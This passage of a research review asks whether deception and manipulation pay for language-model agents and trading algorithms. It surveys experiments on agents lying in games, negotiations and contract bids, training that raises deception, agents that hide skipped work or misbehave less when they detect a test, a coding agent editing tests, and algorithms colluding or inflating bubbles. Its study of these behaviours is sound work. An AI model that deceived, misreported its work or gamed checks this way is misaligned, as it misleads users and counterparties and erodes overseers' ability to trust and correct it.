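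Rauterberg, who has studied trading algorithms with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman, wants regulators to rely less on severe punishment afterwards and more on rules that shape the market in advance. Such rules can remove the gain from manipulation without anyone having to catch the manipulator. Polymarket did this when it began settling its five-minute Bitcoin contract on an average price, without having to prove what the traders or their software had intended.

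## Whether deception pays for language-model agents

Polymarket's averaging rule worked by making manipulation less profitable. Whether language-model agents need similar rules depends on how much they gain by lying, which much of the research on AI deception doesn't measure.

Researchers have measured how often models deceive, whether deceiving raises their payoffs, and whether training on payoffs makes them deceive more. Only the last two measurements can show whether deception deters itself. Suppose one sales agent lies in 80 of every 100 conversations and earns an average of $10 when it lies and $12 when it doesn't. A second agent lies in 5 of every 100 and earns an average of $30 when it lies and $12 when it doesn't. The first agent would do far worse on an honesty test, but training on earnings would teach it to lie less and teach the second to lie more.

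### How often models deceive

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four agents in a game with four rooms. Three rooms held food, and the fourth was a "death room" that took away a point. An agent alone in a food room scored 2, two agents sharing one scored 1 each, and three or more scored nothing. Only one agent knew which room was the death room, and nobody told it to deceive the others. Eight leading models each played the informed agent in 49 games. They deceived the others in 73 percent of games overall, with rates from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

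These rates depend on a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent another agent to the death room. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90 percent of its games. But Casey and colleagues put only one of the 392 games in the category for false statements about a room's safety or about what the agent knew.

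The rates also changed with the instructions. When everyone knew that one player had the information, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90 percent to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100 to 18 percent. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had a large effect only on Claude Opus 5, whose rate fell to 76 percent.

The same model can be honest in one game and deceptive in another. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, publicly announced what they would do, and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but broke it 62 percent of the time in a game where one player had to give up some reward or everyone would lose. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10 to 99 percent.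 Shi and colleagues warn against using these figures to estimate deception in deployed systems.

A false statement can also be an honest mistake, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, checked that a model knew the truth before counting its false statements as lies. They tested 18 models as customer-service agents, using 64 cases in which a written rule entitled the customer to something, such as a refund, and 48 in which the company could rightly refuse. Each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. If it answered correctly, it talked to a simulated customer under instructions that gave it a business reason to refuse but did not tell it to lie. The rate of lying varied widely between model families and between types of business.

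Liu and colleagues also recorded whether each lie worked. In most of their cases, a lie succeeded only if the customer failed to notice it and the company kept what it owed. If an agent lied in 20 conversations and succeeded in 5, its success rate would be 25 percent. This rate comes closer to measuring profit, but it leaves out what the company loses when customers notice a lie.

### Lying and the share of a bargain

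*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) directly compared lies with payoffs. Thirteen models negotiated with one another over a job offer, a licence and the price of a service. In each scenario, every model met every other model six times in each role. Each side's payoff was its share of the "pie", the total that both sides gained compared with walking away. A language model that did not know which models were negotiating judged whether each side had lied and rated the reputation that side's conduct had earned.

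Models that lied more than their opponents got about 1.9 percentage points more of the pie for each standard deviation of the difference in lying. Models with a better reputation than their opponents got about 1.8 points less per standard deviation. Both effects are small. The estimate implies that a negotiator that always lies, facing one that never does, gets about 3.2 points more than if they lied equally often, for example 53.2 percent of the pie instead of 50.

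This is a correlation, because Zhu and colleagues did not control who lied. Suppose that hard bargainers lie in half their negotiations and soft bargainers in a tenth, and that hard bargainers win 55 percent of the pie because they make tougher offers. Liars would then get larger shares even if nobody believed their lies.

The reputation result has the same problem, since the judge may have marked a negotiator down for driving a hard bargain. The rating also came too late to affect the negotiation it described. The result cannot show whether a good reputation would lead to better deals later, which is how reputation is supposed to deter lying.

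Some models do not fit the overall pattern. Grok-4 lied in about 11 percent of negotiations and still got competitive results, while Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40 percent. When price was the only issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied about half the time but was one of the weakest negotiators. Models often lied more in price-only negotiations than in those with several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because claims about costs, urgency or rival quotes are hard to check.

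A test of whether lies cause the gains has to change only what negotiators can say. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) does something similar by removing the messages from some of its negotiations.

In their setup, a buyer and a seller have up to six rounds to agree on a price. In one example, the buyer can get a bag of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so both gain by trading at any price in between. In each round, each sends a message and an offer. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of their two offers.

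Sometimes only one side knew the other's limit. Game theory predicts that the informed side will usually do better, but it did worse with all five models tested. An informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller got 29 percent of the available gain, compared with 48 percent when both sides knew both limits. The informed agents were also dishonest, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, where 1 means claims that are misleading but technically true.

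So these models misled their opponents but gained nothing from it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the agents' offers. The uninformed agents opened with extreme demands, often beyond what the other side could accept, while the informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more.

Removing the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations cut the uninformed buyer's advantage by about half, so the informed seller did better when nobody could talk. The uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but it removed both sides' statements, true as well as false.

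### What a lie earns depends on who believes it

One of the games in *When Agents Lie* shows how little we can learn about payoffs by counting broken promises. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. If all order the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3. If all order the expensive one, each gets 2. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8.

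In groups of five, Llama agents broke their word 98 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 agents 97 percent, but the Llama agents earned an average of 2.99, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents. The Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, whereas the GPT-5.2 agents ended up ordering the expensive dish.

Agents did gain from false announcements when different models played together. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 on average, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced.

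Under the rules of the game, when the Llama agent falls for the other four agents' announcements and orders the cheap dish while they order the expensive one, it gets −1.8 and they get 3.2 each. That is 1.2 more for each of them than if it had ordered the expensive dish too. The average payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap dish about 31 percent of the time among GPT-5.2 agents and 52 percent among Claude agents. The gap in payoffs lasted all ten rounds, even though the agents saw everyone's orders and rated one another's trustworthiness after each round.

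When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, neither fell for the other's announcements. In the opening round, about 90 percent of the agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all announced the expensive dish truthfully. This is the closest these experiments come to deception that deters itself, but lying had not reduced the agents' earnings, which were 2.00 per round both before and after they became honest. They also kept ordering the expensive dish.

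Agents can also keep lying when it neither raises nor lowers their payoff. Groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2 agents earned the same 2.00 and broke their word at least 90 percent of the time in every round.

In *Four Bridges*, the informed agent has a reason to keep quiet because there are only three safe rooms for four agents. If nobody enters the death room and the agents spread out as well as they can, two have to share. An agent equally likely to be any of the four then scores 1.5 on average. If somebody enters the death room, the other three can each have a room to themselves and score 2.

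Yet the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91 percent of games, and whether it was honest or deceptive made little difference. Honest agents lost little by giving a warning because the others often ignored it. When the informed agent named the death room outright, somebody still entered it in 81 percent of games, compared with 95 percent of games where it did not.

The informed agent lost more by being honest when its listeners were more trusting. Casey and colleagues ran further games with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, as the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 31B as the other agents. They made the informed agent more honest either by adjusting its internal activity as it ran or by training it to answer honestly.

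| Informed agent | Games with deception | Games in which it had a food room to itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 86% | 80% |
| Strongest adjustment | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 37% |

These experiments changed one model's honesty, so they are stronger evidence than *PieArena* that deception can benefit an agent. Part of the disadvantage of being honest came from the setup, though. The Gemma agents responded faster than the Qwen agent, so they could act on its warning and take the safe rooms before it had chosen one. Casey and colleagues also could not rule out that the changes had made the Qwen agent a worse player.

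Deception can also accompany better results for a whole group. In the biosphere game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, 44 percent of the agents' announcements about attacks were false when they had no permission to lie, and 65 percent were false when they did. More agents survived when they had permission, whether or not they could remember one another's reputations. Agents with permission also preserved more of the shared biosphere, although they attacked each other slightly more often.

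Most of the additional lies were about whom an agent would attack. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 percent of announcements, which may have made the lies less destructive. The experiment does not show that a liar would have done worse by being honest, because it compared whole groups and did not report whether agents that lied survived more often than those that told the truth. It also used only one model, GPT-5-mini, and few runs of each version.

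### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

The experiments so far mostly show what models do with fixed instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from a previous attempt. In 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a contract. Each had a private profile stating its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client, played by GPT-4o, could not see the profiles and chose a winner based on what the bidders said. Another copy of GPT-4o compared the bids with the profiles and counted deceptive claims.

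Permission to deceive did not help the bidders much. When each made a single proposal, the six models deceived in 84 to 94 percent of sessions without permission and in 90 to 98 percent with it. The average win rate rose only from 5.7 to 6.7 percent, an increase of half a contract per model over 50 scenarios. When the bidders could argue over several turns, the reported win rate was lower with permission in six of seven pairings and unchanged in the other. But if both rivals had permission, their extra lies could have cancelled out, so these results do not show that a bidder would gain nothing if it were the only one lying.

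The agents then reviewed a session, including its result and what their rival had said, and rewrote their own instructions. The table shows what happened when the instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
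| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six models won more contracts and deceived more after the revision. Ying and colleagues conclude that agents under competitive pressure drift towards deception because it helps them win. But nearly every session already contained deception before the revision, when the agents were losing. They may have learned to lie more convincingly, or to address the client's needs better while also lying more. Nobody tested whether the revised bids would still have won without the lies.

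Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour honest strategies as they revised their instructions, and others to favour deceptive ones. Both approaches could win, as Gemini won every contract with honesty guidance and Kimi won 90 percent with deception guidance. The approaches differed when agents applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine new ones. Qwen won all nine after deception guidance but only two-thirds of them after honesty guidance. Ying and colleagues see this as a sign that deception transfers more easily to unfamiliar tasks.

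The agents with honesty guidance still used deception in about 40 percent of their turns. With this guidance, Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without any guidance. Ying and colleagues describe this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore compares different ways of lying and provides little evidence about how an honest bidder would do.

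The paper also calls deception "evolutionarily stable", which would normally mean that no other strategy could displace it once most agents had adopted it. Showing that would require many rounds in which rivals and clients also adapt. In this study, each agent revised its instructions only once, and the client never found out whether the winner could do the work.

### Training on payoffs

Reinforcement learning gives a more direct test because it changes the model itself towards whatever behaviour increases its reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to bargain. Its only reward was its share of the available gain, or nothing if there was no deal. The reward neither favoured nor penalised deception.

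A buyer trained to exploit its knowledge of the seller's limit lowered the price by about 45 percent of the available gain. In the rice example, that is 45 cents on a bag that would otherwise sell for between $1.00 and $2.00. Training the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method. The method that raised it more pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money. Honesty also fell, by 0.35 points on the four-point scale for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. Price and honesty each changed in the same direction as before when the model traded more expensive goods, which it had not trained on.

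The researchers again removed the messages to see where the gains came from. The trained buyer's effect on the price fell from 22 percent of the available gain to 1 percent. Its advantage evidently depended on what it wrote, although this does not show that the false statements were responsible. The trained seller still got high prices without messages, but it closed a deal in only 2.5 percent of negotiations, down from 63 percent. Its gains came from aggressive offers, and the messages apparently helped persuade buyers to accept them.

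These price changes cover only completed deals. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, the trained buyer's payoff still rose by 34 or 37 percent of the available gain, depending on the training method, and the trained seller also gained.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model by having it bargain against itself. It became a less honest seller and made fewer deals, and the two sides together earned less than before. The losses did not make it honest, perhaps because each side could still do better by bargaining hard against the other, much as traders in Zhang's model each gain from manipulation that leaves them worse off as a group.

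El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to please an audience instead of a bargaining partner. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winners. The table shows results from the version of the training in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self minus 50 percent, in percentage points.

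| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, which El and Zou report as an increase of 188.6 percent. Llama's posts became more popular and less deceptive.

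Deception cannot explain most of the improvement in Llama's sales pitches. The trained model misrepresented the product in 2.6 percent of its pitches. Assuming the check for false claims caught them all, those pitches could account for at most 2.6 points of the 5.9-point improvement, even if every one of them won only because of its false claim. The rest must have come from better writing or something else that buyers liked. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

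But a model could learn to lie more even if the lies did not make its messages more appealing. The training reinforced whole messages that the audience liked, including any false claims they contained. The simulated buyers never received a product that fell short of its description, so they had no reason to penalize false claims.

Rewarding profit does not always lead to more deception. In customer-service experiments by Liu and colleagues, none of the rewards designed to favour the business raised the rate of lying by more than chance could explain, whereas training for honesty lowered it. Training based on grades for deception also did not make the model lie more often under a business incentive, but in conversations without that incentive, its remaining lies succeeded more often.

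One possible reason for the difference is that customers in Liu and colleagues' study could look up the company's policy and became more suspicious after catching a lie, whereas a buyer haggling over rice cannot look up the seller's lowest acceptable price. The result could also be specific to the study's rewards and models.

A developer can also make lies less rewarding. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with a reward for completing its task and a penalty for deceiving its partner during the conversation. As with Byrd's penalty for spoofing, an agent that becomes more honest under such training is responding to a penalty the developer added.

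### Incidents in tests and deployment

Evidence from more realistic settings consists mostly of rates and counts of deception. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Smyth and others in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they hid the omission or falsely claimed to have read everything.

In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its agents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total was 19 (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Not all the cases involve deception. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (ABC News, 2026) describes the September reports as covering "unexpected or concerning behavior".

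Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that agents had also taken unauthorised actions online during a British government safety evaluation. In October the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an inquiry that replayed one such scenario with various changes. Newer Claude models misbehaved less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave differently elsewhere.

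Replays of this kind can show what makes misbehaviour more likely, but not whether it benefits the agent, because that requires knowing what the agent would have achieved by behaving honestly. A count of incidents has the further problem that nobody knows how many opportunities to deceive the agents had, so nineteen cases could come from a hundred opportunities or from a billion.

Published cases also give a skewed picture of how well deception works. Known stock manipulations tend to be the ones that succeeded, but an agent's lie enters the record only after someone detects it. If agents told 1,000 lies and people discovered 19, the record would contain only those 19, even if the other 981 had gotten the agents exactly what they wanted.

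## How greater capability changes the balance

The manipulator, its targets, and the overseers who set the rules and look for violations can all become more capable, perhaps at different speeds. Each change affects the profit from manipulation differently, and the table shows the usual effects.

| What the profit depends on | More capable manipulator | More capable targets | More capable overseers |
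| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable responses | Higher: it can plan several steps ahead | Lower, unless their way of learning is itself predictable | Lower if new rules change how prices respond |
| An outside position | Higher: it can push the price more cheaply | Slightly lower: the other side can charge more for the contract | Lower: they can average prices and limit positions |
| A false signal | Higher: the signal is more convincing | Lower if they can check the facts, sometimes higher if they only read other people's trades | Lower if they can verify claims |
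| A low chance of exposure | Higher: it can hide better | Lower | Lower |
| A cheap way to find the strategy | Higher | Lower if they keep changing their behaviour | Lower if they close known loopholes |

### Two speculators and a table of numbers

Competition is one force that can drive manipulators' profits to zero. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether simple trading algorithms compete in this way.

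Each round of the simulated market has a new asset. Two informed speculators learn its value and place orders, and noise traders add random orders. A market maker, who sees only the total, sets a price using data from earlier rounds. Another group of investors ignores the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. Each speculator then earns the difference between value and price on every share it bought.

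Suppose good news makes a share worth $12 more than usual, and every 100 shares the speculators buy raise the price by $1.

| First speculator buys | Second speculator buys | Price rises by | First earns | Second earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If the two speculators compete, each buys 400 shares. If they form a cartel, each buys 300, which earns both of them more but leaves the price further from the true value. The cartel is unstable because either speculator could raise its profit to $2,025 by buying 450 while the other still bought 300.

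Dou and colleagues used Q-learning algorithms as the speculators. Each algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and order size. The situation is the previous round's price, the previous asset's value and the new asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. Each entry is an estimate of how much the order will earn in total, with later rounds counting for less.

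At first the algorithm mostly chooses orders at random. Over time it increasingly chooses the order with the highest entry. After each round it updates the entry for the order it chose:

new entry = 0.99 × old entry + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best entry in the next situation)

If the old entry is 2,000, the profit is 50 and the best entry in the next situation is 1,800, the new entry is 1,997.6. The entry fell even though the order made a profit, because the order led to a worse situation.

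### Collusion by threat and by mistake

Dou and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times, continuing each run until no algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds. In a market with little noise, the algorithms' final profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, which put them about 10 percent above the competitive level.

To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single round. It earned more in that round, but in the next round both algorithms traded aggressively and both earned less than usual. They then gradually returned to holding back. In the example above, a speculator who buys 450 shares gains $225 once. If both speculators then buy 400 shares for two rounds, the one who bought 450 loses $400.

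When the algorithms no longer received the last round's price, they could not detect such a move, and the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation had sustained that profit.

The collusion was stronger when the algorithms gave more weight to later rounds. This patience made honesty profitable for the sales agent who risked losing customers, but here it helps two speculators keep their profits at other traders' expense.

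In a very noisy market, the algorithms also earned more than they would by competing, but without retaliating. They had mistakenly learned to avoid large orders. A large order loses a lot of money if noise traders happen to push the price the same way. After a few such losses, the algorithm's estimate of the order's value falls below its estimates for smaller orders, so it stops choosing the large order and the estimate is never corrected. Overestimates caused by good luck don't last, because the algorithm keeps choosing the order until its results average out.

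An algorithm can reduce this error by giving each new result less weight, but it then takes longer to learn. The next table shows the results for the noisy market. Zero means competitive profits and 100 percent means the profits of a perfect cartel.

| Weight on each new result | First speculator | Second speculator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% for both | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1% for the first, 10% for the second | 120% | 10% |
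| 0.1% for both | 20% | 20% |

Low capability therefore does not guarantee competition, and in this case better learning by both sides nearly restored it. Each speculator also gains by improving alone, which should encourage both to improve. But when Dou and colleagues let the algorithms choose this weight themselves, the algorithms could settle on less accurate learning and keep the higher profits.

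Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these algorithms have none. That is a fair complaint about the word, especially when the algorithms hold back because of a shared mistake. Holding back also isn't manipulation in the usual sense, since nobody sends a false signal. But the algorithms still profit from it, and it still damages prices.

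It is less clear how far the results apply to real markets. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that they are quite credible because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, does not know whether it is in a laboratory. But the simulated market still differs from real ones. The algorithms needed between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, and the market's rules hardly changed during that time. In the main experiments they also used the same learning method, although collusion survived when their settings differed.

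### Planning ahead to create a bubble

The simple algorithms held back from trading, but they did not learn to push a price up and sell at the top. In a second study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the algorithms a planning module to help them anticipate how today's trades will affect later situations.

The new market includes trend-followers, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispriced assets but have limited means. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that when trend-following was strong, the planning algorithms learned to create bubbles together and then sell, without communicating. They could also push a price too low and then buy back.

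Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. Two speculators each buy 1,000 shares at an average of $106, and trend-followers then push the price to $120. If the speculators sell together while the price falls back to $110, they get an average of $115 and each makes $9,000. Without the bubble, each would have made $4,000 from knowing the news.

But once the price reaches $120, each speculator wants to sell first. If one sells all its shares while the price falls from $120 to $115, it makes $11,500. The other sells between $115 and $110 and makes $6,500. Dou calls this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suited both speculators at the start no longer suits them once the price has peaked. It is also hard to punish a speculator who abandons the plan before a large bubble has formed.

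Retaliation can solve the first problem. If the other speculator refuses to join the next bubble, the one who sold early gains $2,500 now but misses $5,000 of profit later. Selling early is then a mistake if another opportunity is more likely than not. The planning algorithms learned a more complicated version of the earlier rule, in which they change how they trade after unexpected prices.

The evolutionary agent of Zhou, Chen and Wei learned such a cycle without a planning module. It learned to buy, push up the price and sell because its score covered the whole trading period. But it was a single large investor, so it did not have to coordinate with anyone. The new result is that several learners can keep to a plan that each has an incentive to abandon.

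The profits still depend on the trend-followers. If they learned from paying $118 for shares that ended up worth $110, they might stop following trends. More capable arbitrageurs could also sell during the rise, although those with limited money may not be able to stop it.

### Exploiting a predictable learner

A target that learns can still be manipulated, because a manipulator who knows how it learns can choose what it experiences. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives an example with two players, a strategist and a learner. Each cell lists the strategist's payoff first and the learner's second.

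| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategist plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Strategist plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom will play Middle, and the strategist then loses 2. If the strategist announced a fixed mixture of Top and Bottom and kept to it, its average payoff would be zero at best.

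Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action that would have earned the most in total so far. The strategist plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500. The table shows what the learner would have earned by playing the same action in every round, for each of its actions.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
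| 506 | −1 | −494 | 0 |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left during the first half. Soon after the switch, Left's total falls below zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total from the first half is so low that it takes the rest of the game to catch up. The strategist collects 2 in nearly every remaining round and averages almost 1 over the whole game.

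The learner ends with a total of about zero. Playing any single action in all 1,000 rounds would have done no better, so the learner has learned well by a common standard called no regret. Deng and colleagues proved that the same trick works against a wide class of learners that favour whichever action has performed best on average, including several standard algorithms.

A learner can protect itself, without being as clever as the strategist, by keeping a more detailed record. For each action, it looks at the rounds when it played that action and checks whether another would have done better in those rounds. Middle would have earned 1 more in every round when the learner played Right. A learner that eliminates errors of this kind has no *swap regret*, and Deng and colleagues proved that a strategist can't gain in the long run by varying its behaviour against such a learner. *The Economics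 of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a general method for converting an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with this protection.

Even with this protection, the strategist can earn what it would get by committing to its best fixed strategy, which can be a lot. The protection can also fail when there are several learners. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider an online marketplace where sellers use pricing algorithms and the owner wants to take as much of their profit as possible. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them together.

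Collina and colleagues found algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without sharing random numbers, but the algorithms have to compute an equilibrium among the sellers in every round. The researchers proved that any algorithms offering both this joint protection and no regret must be slow in some games, unless a problem that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy. More computing power would help in small markets but might not be enough in large ones.

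### Targets that can check the facts

Better bookkeeping helps a target learn from its own results, but a target that can investigate may avoid the loss. In the earlier bluffing example, a share was equally likely to be worth 10 or 14. Large buyers, one in four of whom was bluffing, paid 12.50. Observers then paid 13.50, so a bluffer made 1 per share.

Suppose observers can now recognise half of the bluffs before buying. They pay only 12 per share when they recognise a bluff, but 13.71 otherwise, because a buyer who passes the check looks more trustworthy. The average bluff still makes about 0.36. If observers recognise 80 percent of bluffs, the price after an undetected bluff rises to about 13.88, but the average bluff loses about 0.12.

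Bluffing might become profitable again if it became rarer, since observers would trust large buyers more. The most they could ever pay is 14. If q is the share of bluffs they recognise, the most an average bluff can earn is

(1 − q) × 1.50 − q × 0.50 = 1.50 − 2q

Once observers recognise more than three-quarters of bluffs, bluffing loses money however rare it is, even if no regulator punishes it. Below that level, better checking reduces bluffing but does not end it.

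The target's access to information therefore matters more than its general ability. The information seekers in Aggarwal and Wu's model made manipulation more profitable because they studied other people's trades instead of the company. Human traders may keep an advantage over algorithms here. Goldstein (2026) reports an early theoretical analysis in which humans often still do better, based on the idea that people have sources of information that algorithms lack.

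Checking helps least against a manipulator with an outside position, since other traders gain by selling to someone who overpays.

### More convincing false signals

False signals moved markets long before AI. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the Great Stock Exchange Fraud of 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead. Prices in London rose before the hoax was exposed, and a court convicted several people of conspiracy. A modern manipulator could use a fake video instead of a man in uniform and tailor the story to each listener.

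Checking the facts may not be enough to counter such a signal. A depositor who knows that a video of a failing bank is fake still has a reason to withdraw money before other people, who believe the video, empty the bank.

A manipulator also has to choose how openly to argue for a false claim, because pressing it gives targets a reason to check it, while only hinting at it may persuade fewer people. But the claim doesn't have to be believed for long. A trader who spreads a false rumour, for example, needs people to believe it only until the trader has sold.

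### Rules that work without catching anyone

Overseers have mostly looked for evidence of intent or secret communication. Goldstein points out that this approach fails against algorithms that collude without either. A capable overseer could instead examine what the algorithms do.

Hartline describes research that uses regret to judge whether algorithms are colluding. In the example with two speculators, each buys 300 shares and earns $1,800, but could have earned $2,025 by buying 450 while the other still bought 300. An algorithm that passes up $225 round after round is either learning badly or holding back because it has learned that larger orders bring retaliation. The overseer does not need to know which, but it needs records of the orders and each asset's value.

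This test would be less useful against a planned bubble. The standard measure of regret assumes that a decision affects only the current round's payoff. In a bubble, today's purchases change tomorrow's prices, so an overseer can't hold later prices fixed when calculating what a different purchase would have earned.

Overseers can also change the rules so that an agent gains nothing from dishonesty. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules shape prices, argues that market structure matters more than the sophistication of the traders. It cites experiments in which traders who bid at random, but could not trade at a loss, captured almost as much of the available gains from trade as humans did.

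A second-price auction is a simple example. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $80, an honest bid of $100 wins and gains $20, while a bid of $70 gains nothing. If the highest rival bid is $110, an honest bidder doesn't win the item, while one who bids $120 wins it but loses $10. Honesty is best whatever the others bid, so a cleverer bidder acting alone has nothing to gain from lying. Two bidders can still cheat together, because the price falls if the second-highest bidder agrees to stay out.

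Markets where buyers and sellers both have private information are harder to design. In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when one buyer and one seller each have a private valuation, and either might value the item more, no set of rules can complete every worthwhile trade, make honesty the best policy, keep participation voluntary and avoid a subsidy all at once. Greater capability does not remove this limit, but the loss can be small in a market with many traders. McAfee's method makes honesty the best policy there by giving up at most one worthwhile trade, the one with the least to gain.

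Other rules can remove the speed advantage that capable machines have. A frequent batch auction collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at one price, so submitting an order a microsecond earlier gives no advantage. But no new price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity improved for the stocks of small and medium-sized companies, although individual investors lost more on those of the smaller companies. An overseer has to know whether speed advantages or the gaps between prices do more harm in its own market.

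### The case for more honest agents

One argument that more capable agents will be more honest is that they have better alternatives to cheating. A weak coding agent that can't solve a problem may edit the tests, while a stronger one can just solve the problem. An agent that earns more from honest work also has more to lose if customers leave. Some evidence supports this argument. In *PieArena*, Grok-4 did well while lying in only about a tenth of its negotiations.

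But capability can also increase what an agent gains by lying. The sales agent in the earlier example could make $200 from a lie, but its expected loss was $225, so it did better by being honest. If greater capability doubled its honest income and left the gain from lying at $200, the expected loss would rise to $450, and the agent would have even more reason to be honest. If greater capability doubled only the gain from lying, to $400, the agent would do better by lying. Developers also tend to give stronger agents harder tasks, so the agents may keep running into problems they cannot solve honestly.

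Another argument is that capable agents foresee retaliation, so they may never start cheating their customers. This is probably the best reason to expect more capable agents to manipulate less, because they wouldn't have to try cheating and be punished repeatedly to learn not to do it.

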